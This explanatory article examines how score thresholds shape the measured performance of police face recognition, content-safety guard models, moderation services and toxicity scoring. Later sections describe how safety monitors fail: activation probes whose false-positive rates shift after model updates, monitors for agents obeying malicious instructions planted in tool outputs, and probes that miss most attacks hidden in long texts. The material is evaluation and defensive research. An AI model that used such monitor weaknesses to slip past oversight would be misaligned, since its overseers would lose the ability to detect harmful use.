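Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October for publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only about a week before the public did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

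The fall from 56% to 14% is much larger than the laboratory results would suggest. At a threshold of 0.90, the software still found 91.9% of the people in NPL's gallery. Forces may have lost mostly wrong matches or many correct ones.

If police images were as good as NPL's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, the software would have found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database. If only 14% of searches then produced a possible match, at most about 15% could have been for someone in the database. Before the change, 56% of searches had produced a possible match. At least 41 of those 56 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters of the searches that produced a possible match, would therefore have returned only the wrong people. On this account, the leads that the forces complained about losing would have wasted their time.

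But police images are often much worse than NPL's. A blurred picture from a security camera can get a low score even when the software has found the right person, so a higher threshold could remove many correct matches. In that case the forces lost real suspects, and their complaint was justified. Both explanations are probably partly right. Police could find out how much each contributed by rerunning, at both thresholds, the searches from solved cases in which other evidence had established who was in the picture.

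The lower threshold also creates more work. If 56% of 25,000 monthly searches return possible matches, officers have 14,000 sets to check, compared with 3,500 at 14%. Patrick Grother argued that a very low threshold may be acceptable in a serious case with a suspect to identify, if officers have the time. That argument is harder to apply to hundreds of thousands of routine searches a year.

### What does "over 99%" reveal about the secret setting?

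The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office said that, at that threshold, the software would find the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the gallery. In NPL's test, the software found the right person in 97.4% of such searches at 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.8% at 0.70, so the threshold is probably around 0.80 or lower.

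NPL says that the thresholds for its statistical analysis should be within the range police use, and it chose 0.80 to analyze false positives. This makes 0.80 a reasonable guess, but 0.75 and 0.70 fit the Home Office's statement just as well. These thresholds gave very different results in the test, where the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at 0.80 and 71.6% at 0.70.

The "over 99%" figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. It doesn't measure what share of matches are correct, or how often a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a stranger. The software would score 99.9% on this measure even with no threshold. The figure also comes from NPL's clear photos, so it can't be taken as the success rate for images from security cameras.

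The Home Office acknowledged that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". Presumably it meant searches in which the right person is not in the database. Officers can't know in advance which searches those are, and such searches could easily be the majority.

### Can human review make up for a low threshold?

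The Home Office's main defense is that people make the decisions and police treat the software's results as intelligence rather than evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. According to the chiefs' council documents, as of November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database.

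Human review can limit the harm from false matches, because a wrong face that an operator rejects in a few seconds does little damage. But the job is hard, since operators see only the faces that the software found most similar out of millions, and NPL did not measure how often they catch its mistakes. Even good review would not necessarily remove the bias. If operators rejected 95% of false matches in every group, the rates at the 0.80 threshold would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.005% for white women. Far fewer people would be affected, but the ratio between the two groups would stay the same.

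The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on forces recognizing and reporting their own mistakes. It also leaves out people police questioned but did not arrest, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many there were. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told them that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, complained more broadly about police accuracy claims, saying in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* that forces in England and Wales were "marking their own homework".

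The Home Office also pointed to a new algorithm it had already bought. The algorithm would not help people who appeared in searches before it was introduced, and the police could reduce the bias immediately by returning to the higher threshold they had abandoned.

### Live cameras need a stricter setting

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, usually of a few thousand people. The Metropolitan Police uses software from a different company, NEC. NPL tested that software with the same group of volunteers and reported in 2023 that, at a threshold of 0.6, its performance did not differ by a statistically significant amount between demographic groups. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.6 on NEC's scale can be stricter than 0.80 on Cognitec's, the scale used for the national database.

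Live facial recognition needs a low false-alert rate because it scans so many faces. The Metropolitan Police scanned roughly three million in 2024–25. If 2.7% of them had produced a false alert, as in NPL's Cognitec test at 0.80, officers would have received about 81,000 false alerts. They received ten. A live alert also leaves officers little time to look for other evidence, because the person is walking away. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified, says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He was suing the force when Wilding and Boffey wrote about him.

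Those ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, so a passer-by had about a one in 300,000 chance of setting one off. They were also 0.5% of the Met's 2,077 alerts, so for someone officers stopped after an alert, the chance that the cameras were wrong was about one in 208. If half as many wanted people had walked past, the chance that an alert was wrong would have nearly doubled, while a passer-by's risk would have stayed the same.

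The same issue affects newer results. The Met says its pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million people and produced "just one false alert", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. One false alert is about 0.0002% of the faces scanned. Statewatch adds that the force had not released the full evaluation. The Home Office credits the pilot with 173 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, no more than 0.6% of alerts were wrong, which is consistent with the Met's earlier results.

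Some deployments have moved to a higher threshold. Cameras at the port of Holyhead in Wales ran at 0.64 in November 2025, according to the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). Three of the deployments there scanned 3,571 faces and produced one alert, which was correct. But the Met's earlier false-alert rate would produce only about 0.01 false alerts among that many faces, so this isn't evidence that 0.64 works better than 0.6. Deployment records also don't count the wanted people missed because of a higher threshold.

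NPL found no significant difference at 0.6, but errors were rare at that threshold, so even a real difference would have been hard to detect. Its result for Cognitec at 0.85 has the same weakness. Concern about live systems has continued, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) reported that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition because of possible problems with accuracy and bias.

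### The 2026 inspection and the replacement algorithm

By the time the government published NPL's results in December 2025, it had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used retrospective searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

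That is about 216,000 searches with a possible match. At the 14% rate under the higher threshold, there would have been about 41,000. The actual rate is well above the 56% from before police raised the threshold in 2024. Police may have lowered the threshold further, but a larger database, better images or a different way of counting could also explain the increase.

The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Both findings weaken the Home Office's defense, which depends on people checking matches carefully. The missing records also make it harder to find out whom the bias affected. Forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted, which is a privacy problem and gives the software more chances to return a stranger who should not have been in the gallery.

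The replacement algorithm is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to start operating in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says forces will be able to introduce it "from next year". The same announcement promises a new law and an independent watchdog.

NPL has tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for the planned national face-matching service, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). In 2025 the Home Office said that police could use its replacement algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. By November 2026 it was calling the algorithm "without bias". The earlier description was more careful because it limited the claim to certain settings. Even the old Cognitec software had a setting, 0.90, at which NPL found no false positives for any group, but the police had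 given up a higher threshold because they lost too many matches. A better algorithm could give them more correct matches at a strict threshold, and so less reason to lower it. The November announcement does not give the threshold at which forces will run the new one.

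## How does the cut-off decide how well a content classifier appears to work?

Developers who test content classifiers usually keep the threshold at 0.5, whereas British police tried two thresholds for their face searches and argued about both. Keeping 0.5 can change which classifier looks best. A guard model that consistently gives low scores can look much weaker than it is, and two guards with nearly equal headline results can behave very differently at the threshold a company needs. Some arguments about thresholds are actually about what counts as harmful, and changing the threshold can't settle those.

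### Why 0.5 can make a good guard look bad

At a threshold of 0.5, a guard model picks whichever word is more likely, "safe" or "unsafe", but at 0.1 it flags a text even if "safe" is up to nine times as likely as "unsafe".

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tried a range of thresholds on three models, using safe and harmful texts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Two of the models, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, are guards that their developers trained for this task. The third, Google's Gemma-3 27B, is a general language model that the researchers told to classify the texts. They measured performance with the F1 score:

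F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that are flagged. For the two trained guards, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so testing them at 0.5 understated how well they could perform. Gemma's results hardly changed with the threshold, and it flagged too many harmless texts at every setting.

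The low peak is partly due to how F1 is calculated. The formula above equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful texts. Suppose a guard flags one more text, which has a probability *q* of being harmful. On average this adds 2*q* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if *q* is more than half the current F1. A well-calibrated guard whose best F1 is 0.86 would therefore reach it at a threshold of 0.43, and no well-calibrated guard needs a threshold above 0.5. But a peak near 0.1 is too low for this to explain fully. The two guards must also have scored many harmful texts too low, while still ranking texts well enough for a lower threshold to work.

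However, a developer shouldn't copy the 0.1 threshold. The researchers found the peak on the same texts they used to measure performance, which makes the guards look slightly better than they are, and the best threshold for F1 depends on what share of the texts is harmful.

### How the threshold changes a ranking

Tasawong and colleagues rank guards mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which, like the area under the ROC curve, covers every threshold. They also report F1 scores and false positive rates, each at a single threshold. In their general English test, 349 of the 600 prompts were harmful. The recall figures below are calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates. The last column estimates what F1 would be if only 1% of prompts were harmful and the guards' error rates stayed the same.

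| Guard | AUPRC | False positive rate | Recall | F1 in the test | F1 if 1% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 89.3 | 44.2% | 97% | 84.6 | 4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 93.9 | 12.0% | 79% | 84.1 | 12 |
| LionGuard-2 | 85.6 | 46.2% | 91% | 81.1 | 4 |
| LakeraGuard | 82.4 | 12.4% | 70% | 78.3 | 10 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 5.2% | 54% | 68.1 | 16 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 83.1 | 5.2% | 30% | 44.8 | 9 |
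| A filter that flags everything | 58.2 | 100% | 100% | 73.6 | 2 |

ShieldGemma 2B scores slightly higher than LakeraGuard on AUPRC but more than 33 points lower on F1. A buyer who looked only at F1 would reject ShieldGemma 2B, while one willing to choose a threshold might find the two about equally good.

The last row shows that an F1 score means little without the false positive rate. More than half of the test prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked every message would beat OpenAI's service on F1. Gemma has the highest F1 in the table even though it wrongly flags 44% of harmless prompts, which would make it useless for most chatbots. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, OpenAI's service would rank first and Gemma would fall almost to the bottom. That doesn't make OpenAI's service the best guard, because it misses nearly half of the harmful prompts and the others could raise their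 thresholds. But this F1 ranking is little help in choosing a guard for ordinary traffic.

The results in Burmese show why it helps to report both kinds of measure. ShieldGemma 2B caught only about 15 of the 349 harmful prompts, but its AUPRC was 74.0, well above the 58 expected from random scores. A lower threshold would have caught many more. OpenAI's service had an F1 of zero and an AUPRC of 58.3, so its scores were no better than chance and changing the threshold could not have helped.

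### A guard with almost nothing to adjust

The threshold matters little for Gemma and even less for guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In July 2026 Na compared one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with his own ResponseGuard, which gives a score without written reasoning. Both check a chatbot's answers, including answers about images. Their average F1 scores were almost the same, at 76.56 for GuardReasoner-VL-3B and 77.31 for ResponseGuard.

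99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When Na limited false positives to 1% of harmless answers, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

F1 measures a guard at only one threshold, so a guard can have a high F1 without having any other useful setting. Suppose a guard gives a score of one to 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, and zero to the rest. Its results look respectable at a threshold of 0.5, but any other threshold between zero and one gives the same results. The only way to reduce its false positive rate to 1% is to discard nine in ten flags at random, which also reduces recall from 80% to 8%. If another guard had the same results at 0.5 but more varied scores, raising the threshold would remove its least certain flags first and could lose far fewer correct ones.

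Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of tests, and he gives no matching recall figure for ResponseGuard when discussing the 1% limit. But the result agrees with what Chegini and colleagues found when they trained a guard to reason, so it is probably not specific to one model.

ResponseGuard's more varied scores do help identify uncertain cases, which could then go to a human reviewer, for example. This isn't possible with a guard that scores every case as certain. When Na set aside the half of cases with the least confident scores, ResponseGuard's error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases.

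A classifier with varied scores can still have a bad default threshold. Na also had ResponseGuard check answers after every sentence, so that it could stop a harmful one before the chatbot finished writing. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. By the formula for repeated tries, a false positive rate of only 3.3% per sentence would interrupt that many harmless answers if each had ten sentences and the errors were independent. A threshold that works well for whole answers may therefore be much too low for checking them sentence by sentence.

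### When the disagreement is about what counts as harmful

In the tests so far, the labels stayed fixed and only the guard's verdicts changed. But platforms also disagree about what the labels should be. For example, X allows consensually produced adult content if users mark it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem in *FlexGuard*. Human annotators, working from an AI model's draft labels, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers into five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The test has three definitions of harm. The strict one counts only benign texts as safe, the moderate one also allows low-severity texts, and the loose one allows moderate-severity texts too. Half of the texts are harmful under the strict definition and a quarter under the loose one.

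The choice of definition changes which guard scores higher. Ding and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with OpenAI's GPT-5, choosing a separate threshold for Qwen3Guard and writing separate instructions for GPT-5 under each definition. On prompts, Qwen3Guard led by 83.0 to 71.0 under the strict definition, but GPT-5 led by 71.3 to 67.1 under the loose one. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop comes from the smaller share of prompts that count as harmful under the loose definition. For that reason alone, the F1 of a guard with 83% recall and a 17% false positive rate would drop from 83 to 71. But GPT-5's score did not fall despite the same change, so the definition of harm must matter as well.

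(That Qwen3Guard has an adjustable threshold at all is a point of dispute. Wang and Li, who make a competing guard, argue that it can't have one because it writes its verdict inside a line of text. Ding and colleagues took the probabilities from the word that gives the verdict, and this seems to have worked.)

Choosing a threshold by F1 can also fail badly. LlamaGuard-3 8B's F1 on prompts under the strict definition rose from 48.3 with its ordinary verdicts to 66.67 after Ding and colleagues picked a threshold for it. But 66.67 is exactly what a filter would score by flagging everything when half the prompts are harmful. The F1 of WildGuard, another guard, on answers under the moderate definition fell from 77.5 to 54.55, which is again exactly the score for flagging everything. Both thresholds were probably so low that the guards flagged every text, which would have been obvious from the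 false positive rate.

Ding and colleagues' own guard, FlexGuard, gives each text a severity score from 0 to 100. They suggest thresholds of 20 for the strict definition, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one, which gave F1 scores on prompts of 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6. FlexGuard's lowest F1 was higher than the lowest F1 of any rival, but Ding and colleagues had trained it on severity scores from an AI model that followed the same rubric as the test's annotators. That gave it an advantage, because most rivals had not learned to judge severity by that rubric.

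Their approach still usefully distinguishes severity from confidence. An ordinary guard's score shows how confident it is that a text breaks a rule, and it can be certain that a text breaks a minor one. Suppose a guard gives 0.95 to a crude insult and 0.4 to an oddly worded question that may be about making a bomb. If a platform that wants to tolerate insults raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, the guard will still block the insult but let the bomb question through. The platform disagrees with the label given to insults, so it needs a different rule for them rather than a higher threshold.

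Severity is hard to agree on, even with a shared rubric. The AI model that drafted the labels for Ding and colleagues matched the human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators disagreed about texts on local customs and taboos. For example, some thought a text criticizing Thailand's royal family was safe, and others thought it was unsafe. The researchers labeled such cases "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. In the part of the test about things people should not do in each country, about 6% of answers were clearly harmful and about a third were sensitive. Counting the sensitive answers as harmful therefore raised the share that a guard was supposed to flag to more than a third.

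### What the moderation services set by default

Many developers don't run a guard model themselves but send text to a moderation service, which checks it separately from any filters built into a chatbot. The service's default cut-off is then the closest thing to a standard setting.

OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole text, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or violence. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to start with the overall flag and treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It warns that a chatbot's refusal can set off the flag if it discusses the harmful subject. A safety test that counted every flagged answer as harmful would therefore count some refusals as failures. OpenAI also says developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust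 them when it updates the model.

Neither the guide nor OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the thresholds behind the flags. The latter reports an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer who follows OpenAI's advice to start with the flag therefore can't learn from either document how often it misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

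This has left some developers guessing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one asked whether a sexual content score of 50% meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". The developer took the score as a measure of severity, but OpenAI defines it as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Another poster wanted OpenAI to return the threshold with each result. Publishing the thresholds would take OpenAI little effort, though it might help people write messages that score just below them.

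Software built on OpenAI's moderation service can add its own default threshold. Mozilla.ai publishes a tool that blocks a text if OpenAI flags it or if any category score is above 0.5, according to the documentation page *OpenAI moderation guardrail*. The page describes OpenAI's flag as conservative, meaning that it lets borderline content through, and suggests a lower threshold for developers who want to block more. Raising the threshold can't make the tool more lenient than OpenAI's default, because the tool still blocks everything OpenAI flags.

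Other services return a few levels instead of a continuous score, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. According to Tasawong and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor gives one from 0 to 3, and LakeraGuard uses five labels from "unlikely" to "confident". To compare the services, the researchers spread each scale evenly between 0 and 1, so an Azure score of 3 became 0.429 and a 4 became 0.572. Applying the usual threshold of 0.5 would then treat 4 as harmful and 3 as safe because of the conversion, not because Microsoft or the customer had chosen that cut-off.

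### How toxicity research came to depend on Perspective

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of online comments since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering users no direct help in moving to a replacement, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

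Perspective returned a score from 0 to 1, and its users chose the threshold. By default, the comment software Talk rejected comments that scored above 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*. Researchers often used 0.7. A news site could therefore accept a comment that scored 0.75 while a study counted it as toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 50 used it to study online discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the thresholds were often arbitrary and that many papers did not report them. Jigsaw recommended thresholds, but it had tested them only on particular collections of text.

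Changing the threshold can reverse which of two chatbots appears more toxic. Suppose each gives 1,000 answers, and a classifier scores 100 of the first chatbot's answers at 0.6 for toxicity and 30 of the second's at 0.9, with all the rest near zero. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels 10% of the first chatbot's answers toxic and 3% of the second's. At 0.7, it labels none of the first's toxic and still 3% of the second's. If a paper reported only one of these results, without its threshold, readers could not tell that the ranking might reverse.

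Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than on most websites, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance that a comment on those sites was toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate for that dataset, a comment scoring 0.7 would have only about an 11% chance of being toxic on a forum where 5% of comments were.

For some uses, no threshold would have worked. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Perspective scores toxicity, which is different from incivility, and changing the threshold could not fix that mismatch. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Any threshold between those scores would catch the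 English insult and miss the Hindi one.

Developers also used Perspective both to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to grade the finished models. This could hide Perspective's mistakes. It flagged African American English too often, so filtering removed too much of it from the training data. A model that then rarely wrote in that dialect would get a good toxicity score, partly because it had learned to avoid harmless language that Perspective flagged. Changing the threshold for the final test would not restore the text that an earlier threshold had removed.

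Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the service without announcing it, so the same text could cross a threshold one year and fall below it the next. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can check how results on those texts change at other thresholds. They won't be able to do this for texts outside that collection if a study kept only a label of "toxic" or "not toxic".

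## Does a threshold keep its meaning when the model or the data changes?

A threshold usually loses its meaning when the model or the data changes, because the false positive rate at a threshold of, say, 0.8 depends on both. Developers normally choose the threshold using a calibration set, which contains examples like those they expect in use. If they can accept false positives on 1% of harmless messages and have 1,000 harmless examples, they set the threshold at about the tenth highest score. If they later retrain the model, or users start writing about other things, the scores change, and the same threshold may flag more or less than 1% of harmless messages.

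A modest shift in scores can make a fixed threshold flag many more harmless messages. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 of these standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and the system flags 15% of harmless messages. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change, and anyone who checked only the AUC would miss the problem.

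### Frozen probes on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found nearly the same jump in a real update. They studied probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Google has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Probes need little extra compute because the model already produces this activity, but any retraining can change it.

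Shire and Kim trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with its successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates to open models of up to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi families. They also tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

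The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows six of these comparisons. Base models have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chat models.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
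| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, both chat | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) If 1% of 100,000 prompts were harmful, the probe would have caught about 400 of them before the update and 790 after it, but its false flags would have risen from 1,000 to 15,000. The share of flags that were correct would have fallen from 28% to 5%. Someone who tested only harmful prompts would have seen the detection rate nearly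 double and concluded that the update had improved the guard.

The last row is more worrying because the probe missed most of the harmful prompts after the update, although it also flagged far fewer harmless ones. An operator would probably notice if a filter started blocking ordinary requests, because users tend to complain, but few people will report that a filter has become too lenient.

The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. An earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), counted a probe as out of date if its AUC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. None of the 18 would count as out of date by that standard. The study found that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) often made probes out of date, while quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory) mostly did not.

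It is harder to tell which updates are dangerous. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, which were mostly updates from base to chat models. It doubled or halved in only three of the other nine, which were mostly updates to models that already had some chat training. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

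Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner comparison. They trained the same Mistral model for the same number of steps on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false positive rate was typically off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general data and about ten with the safety data. Safety training may therefore push a guard's false positive rate further from its target than general training does, though they ran each kind of training only once.

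A looser threshold makes large relative changes in the false positive rate less common, but the rate can still rise by more percentage points. When Shire and Kim set the threshold for 5% false positives, the rate doubled or halved in six comparisons instead of 11. For the Mistral update in the first row, it rose from 5% to roughly 26%, an increase of 21 percentage points, compared with 14 at the stricter threshold.

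To correct the false positive rate, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With its new threshold, the Mistral probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update, so its apparent improvement to 79.1% had come entirely from flagging more prompts overall. Shire and Kim report results for the new thresholds only for those nine comparisons, which don't include the update that halved detection.

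### The same threshold on different models

The problem is worse when a developer replaces one model with an unrelated one. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six small gate models for an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a hint. The gate decides at each pause whether a hint would help. It uses a score and a threshold as a safety filter does, though it is not one. Talukder and Haque ran all six gates on the same 28,058 pauses and found the threshold at which each one kept false alarms within a given limit.

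| Gate model | Threshold for 1% false alarms | For 2% | For 5% | Needed hints caught at the 2% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.545 | 69.8% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.565 | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.115 | 55.0% |

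The threshold that gave 2% false alarms ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across the gates. The largest loss from using another model's threshold was 28.0 F1 points, for Gemma-3-270M. The conventional threshold of 0.5 would not have made a fair comparison either, because four gates would have exceeded 5% false alarms while the two Gemma models stayed below 1%. The gates' scores all run from 0 to 1 but are on different scales, as are the scores of different face recognition algorithms.

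### The same threshold on different data

A threshold's meaning can also change when the software stays the same. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested whether detectors can tell AI-written social media posts about disasters from human ones, because fake calls for help could send rescuers to the wrong place. It set thresholds on 6,000 texts about 42 disasters, then applied them unchanged to 12,000 texts about nine other disasters.

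Thresholds meant to flag 5% of human posts actually flagged between 1.4% and 6.7%, depending on the detector. Those meant to flag 1% flagged between 0.1% and 1.4%. Of the 15 off-the-shelf detectors, 12 fell below the 5% target and 14 fell below the 1% target.

A detector with a lower false positive rate than its operator chose is running at a stricter setting than intended, so it catches less. Zhou and Zhan retrained the last layer of one detector, OSM-Det, on disaster posts. At the threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the retrained version flagged 1.7% of human posts and caught 28.1% of AI posts. A threshold that gave 5% false positives on the new posts would have caught 40.0% of the AI posts.

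No threshold could make the off-the-shelf detectors good at telling AI posts from human posts. Their AUCs ranged from 0.402 to 0.521, which is about as good as guessing or worse. At its default threshold of 0.5, the original OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of AI posts and 37.8% of human posts. Raising the threshold to 0.9972 reduced those rates to 10.4% and 6.7%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a larger error, this time towards too many false alarms. The monitors had to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The agent tried each task ten times, and a false alarm was counted if a monitor flagged at least one safe attempt. Gao chose thresholds that would very probably keep the false alarm rate below 10% if new tasks resembled the old ones, but the rate on the new tasks was between 18.7% and 20.0%. For the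 monitor with the 18.7% rate, Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks must have differed from the old ones in some way that affected the scores.

Sometimes a change in the data makes the classifier itself fail. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, describes tests in which Google DeepMind's standard probes, trained on short texts, missed 99% of attacks in long ones. These probes average their readings over the whole text, so a short harmful passage affects the result less in a long document. A different probe design reduced the misses to 3% without training on long texts.

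### When a vendor updates the model

An evaluation result therefore holds only for one version of a system and one population of inputs. When a vendor controls the model, an update can invalidate the result even if the customer's settings stay the same. This may have happened between the ACLU's two tests of Rekognition at an 80% threshold.

In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI announced a more accurate model and new scores, which it had calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content belongs in a category. So a developer who had chosen a threshold of 0.3 for the old scores could not assume that 0.3 would still block the same messages.

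Developers can avoid surprise updates by naming a fixed model version. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists both a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and omni-moderation-latest, which presumably switches to each new model as OpenAI releases it. Even with a fixed version, what users write can change. OpenAI says its published test results used datasets available in September 2024 and don't cover newer ones.

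### What re-calibration and monitoring cost

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes that vendors do the recalibration. Before each release, the vendor runs the new model on harmless examples and converts its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a 1% false positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. Customers can then keep their thresholds. In a test on credit card fraud, the threshold for a 0.1% rate flagged 0.1005% of new legitimate transactions. But Berlin tested only one fraud model, and a customer whose traffic differs from the vendor's examples would still get a different rate.

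The main cost is collecting enough harmless examples. Berlin gives a rule of thumb for the number needed, *n*, where *p* is the intended false positive rate and *r* is the acceptable error as a fraction of that rate:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

| Intended false positive rate | Examples needed to be within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
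| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

By this rule, the 1,000 prompts that Shire and Kim used are rather few for a 1% target. Their repaired rates averaged close to the target over many random splits, but an operator re-sets the threshold only once and could easily get a rate between 0.4% and 1.6%.

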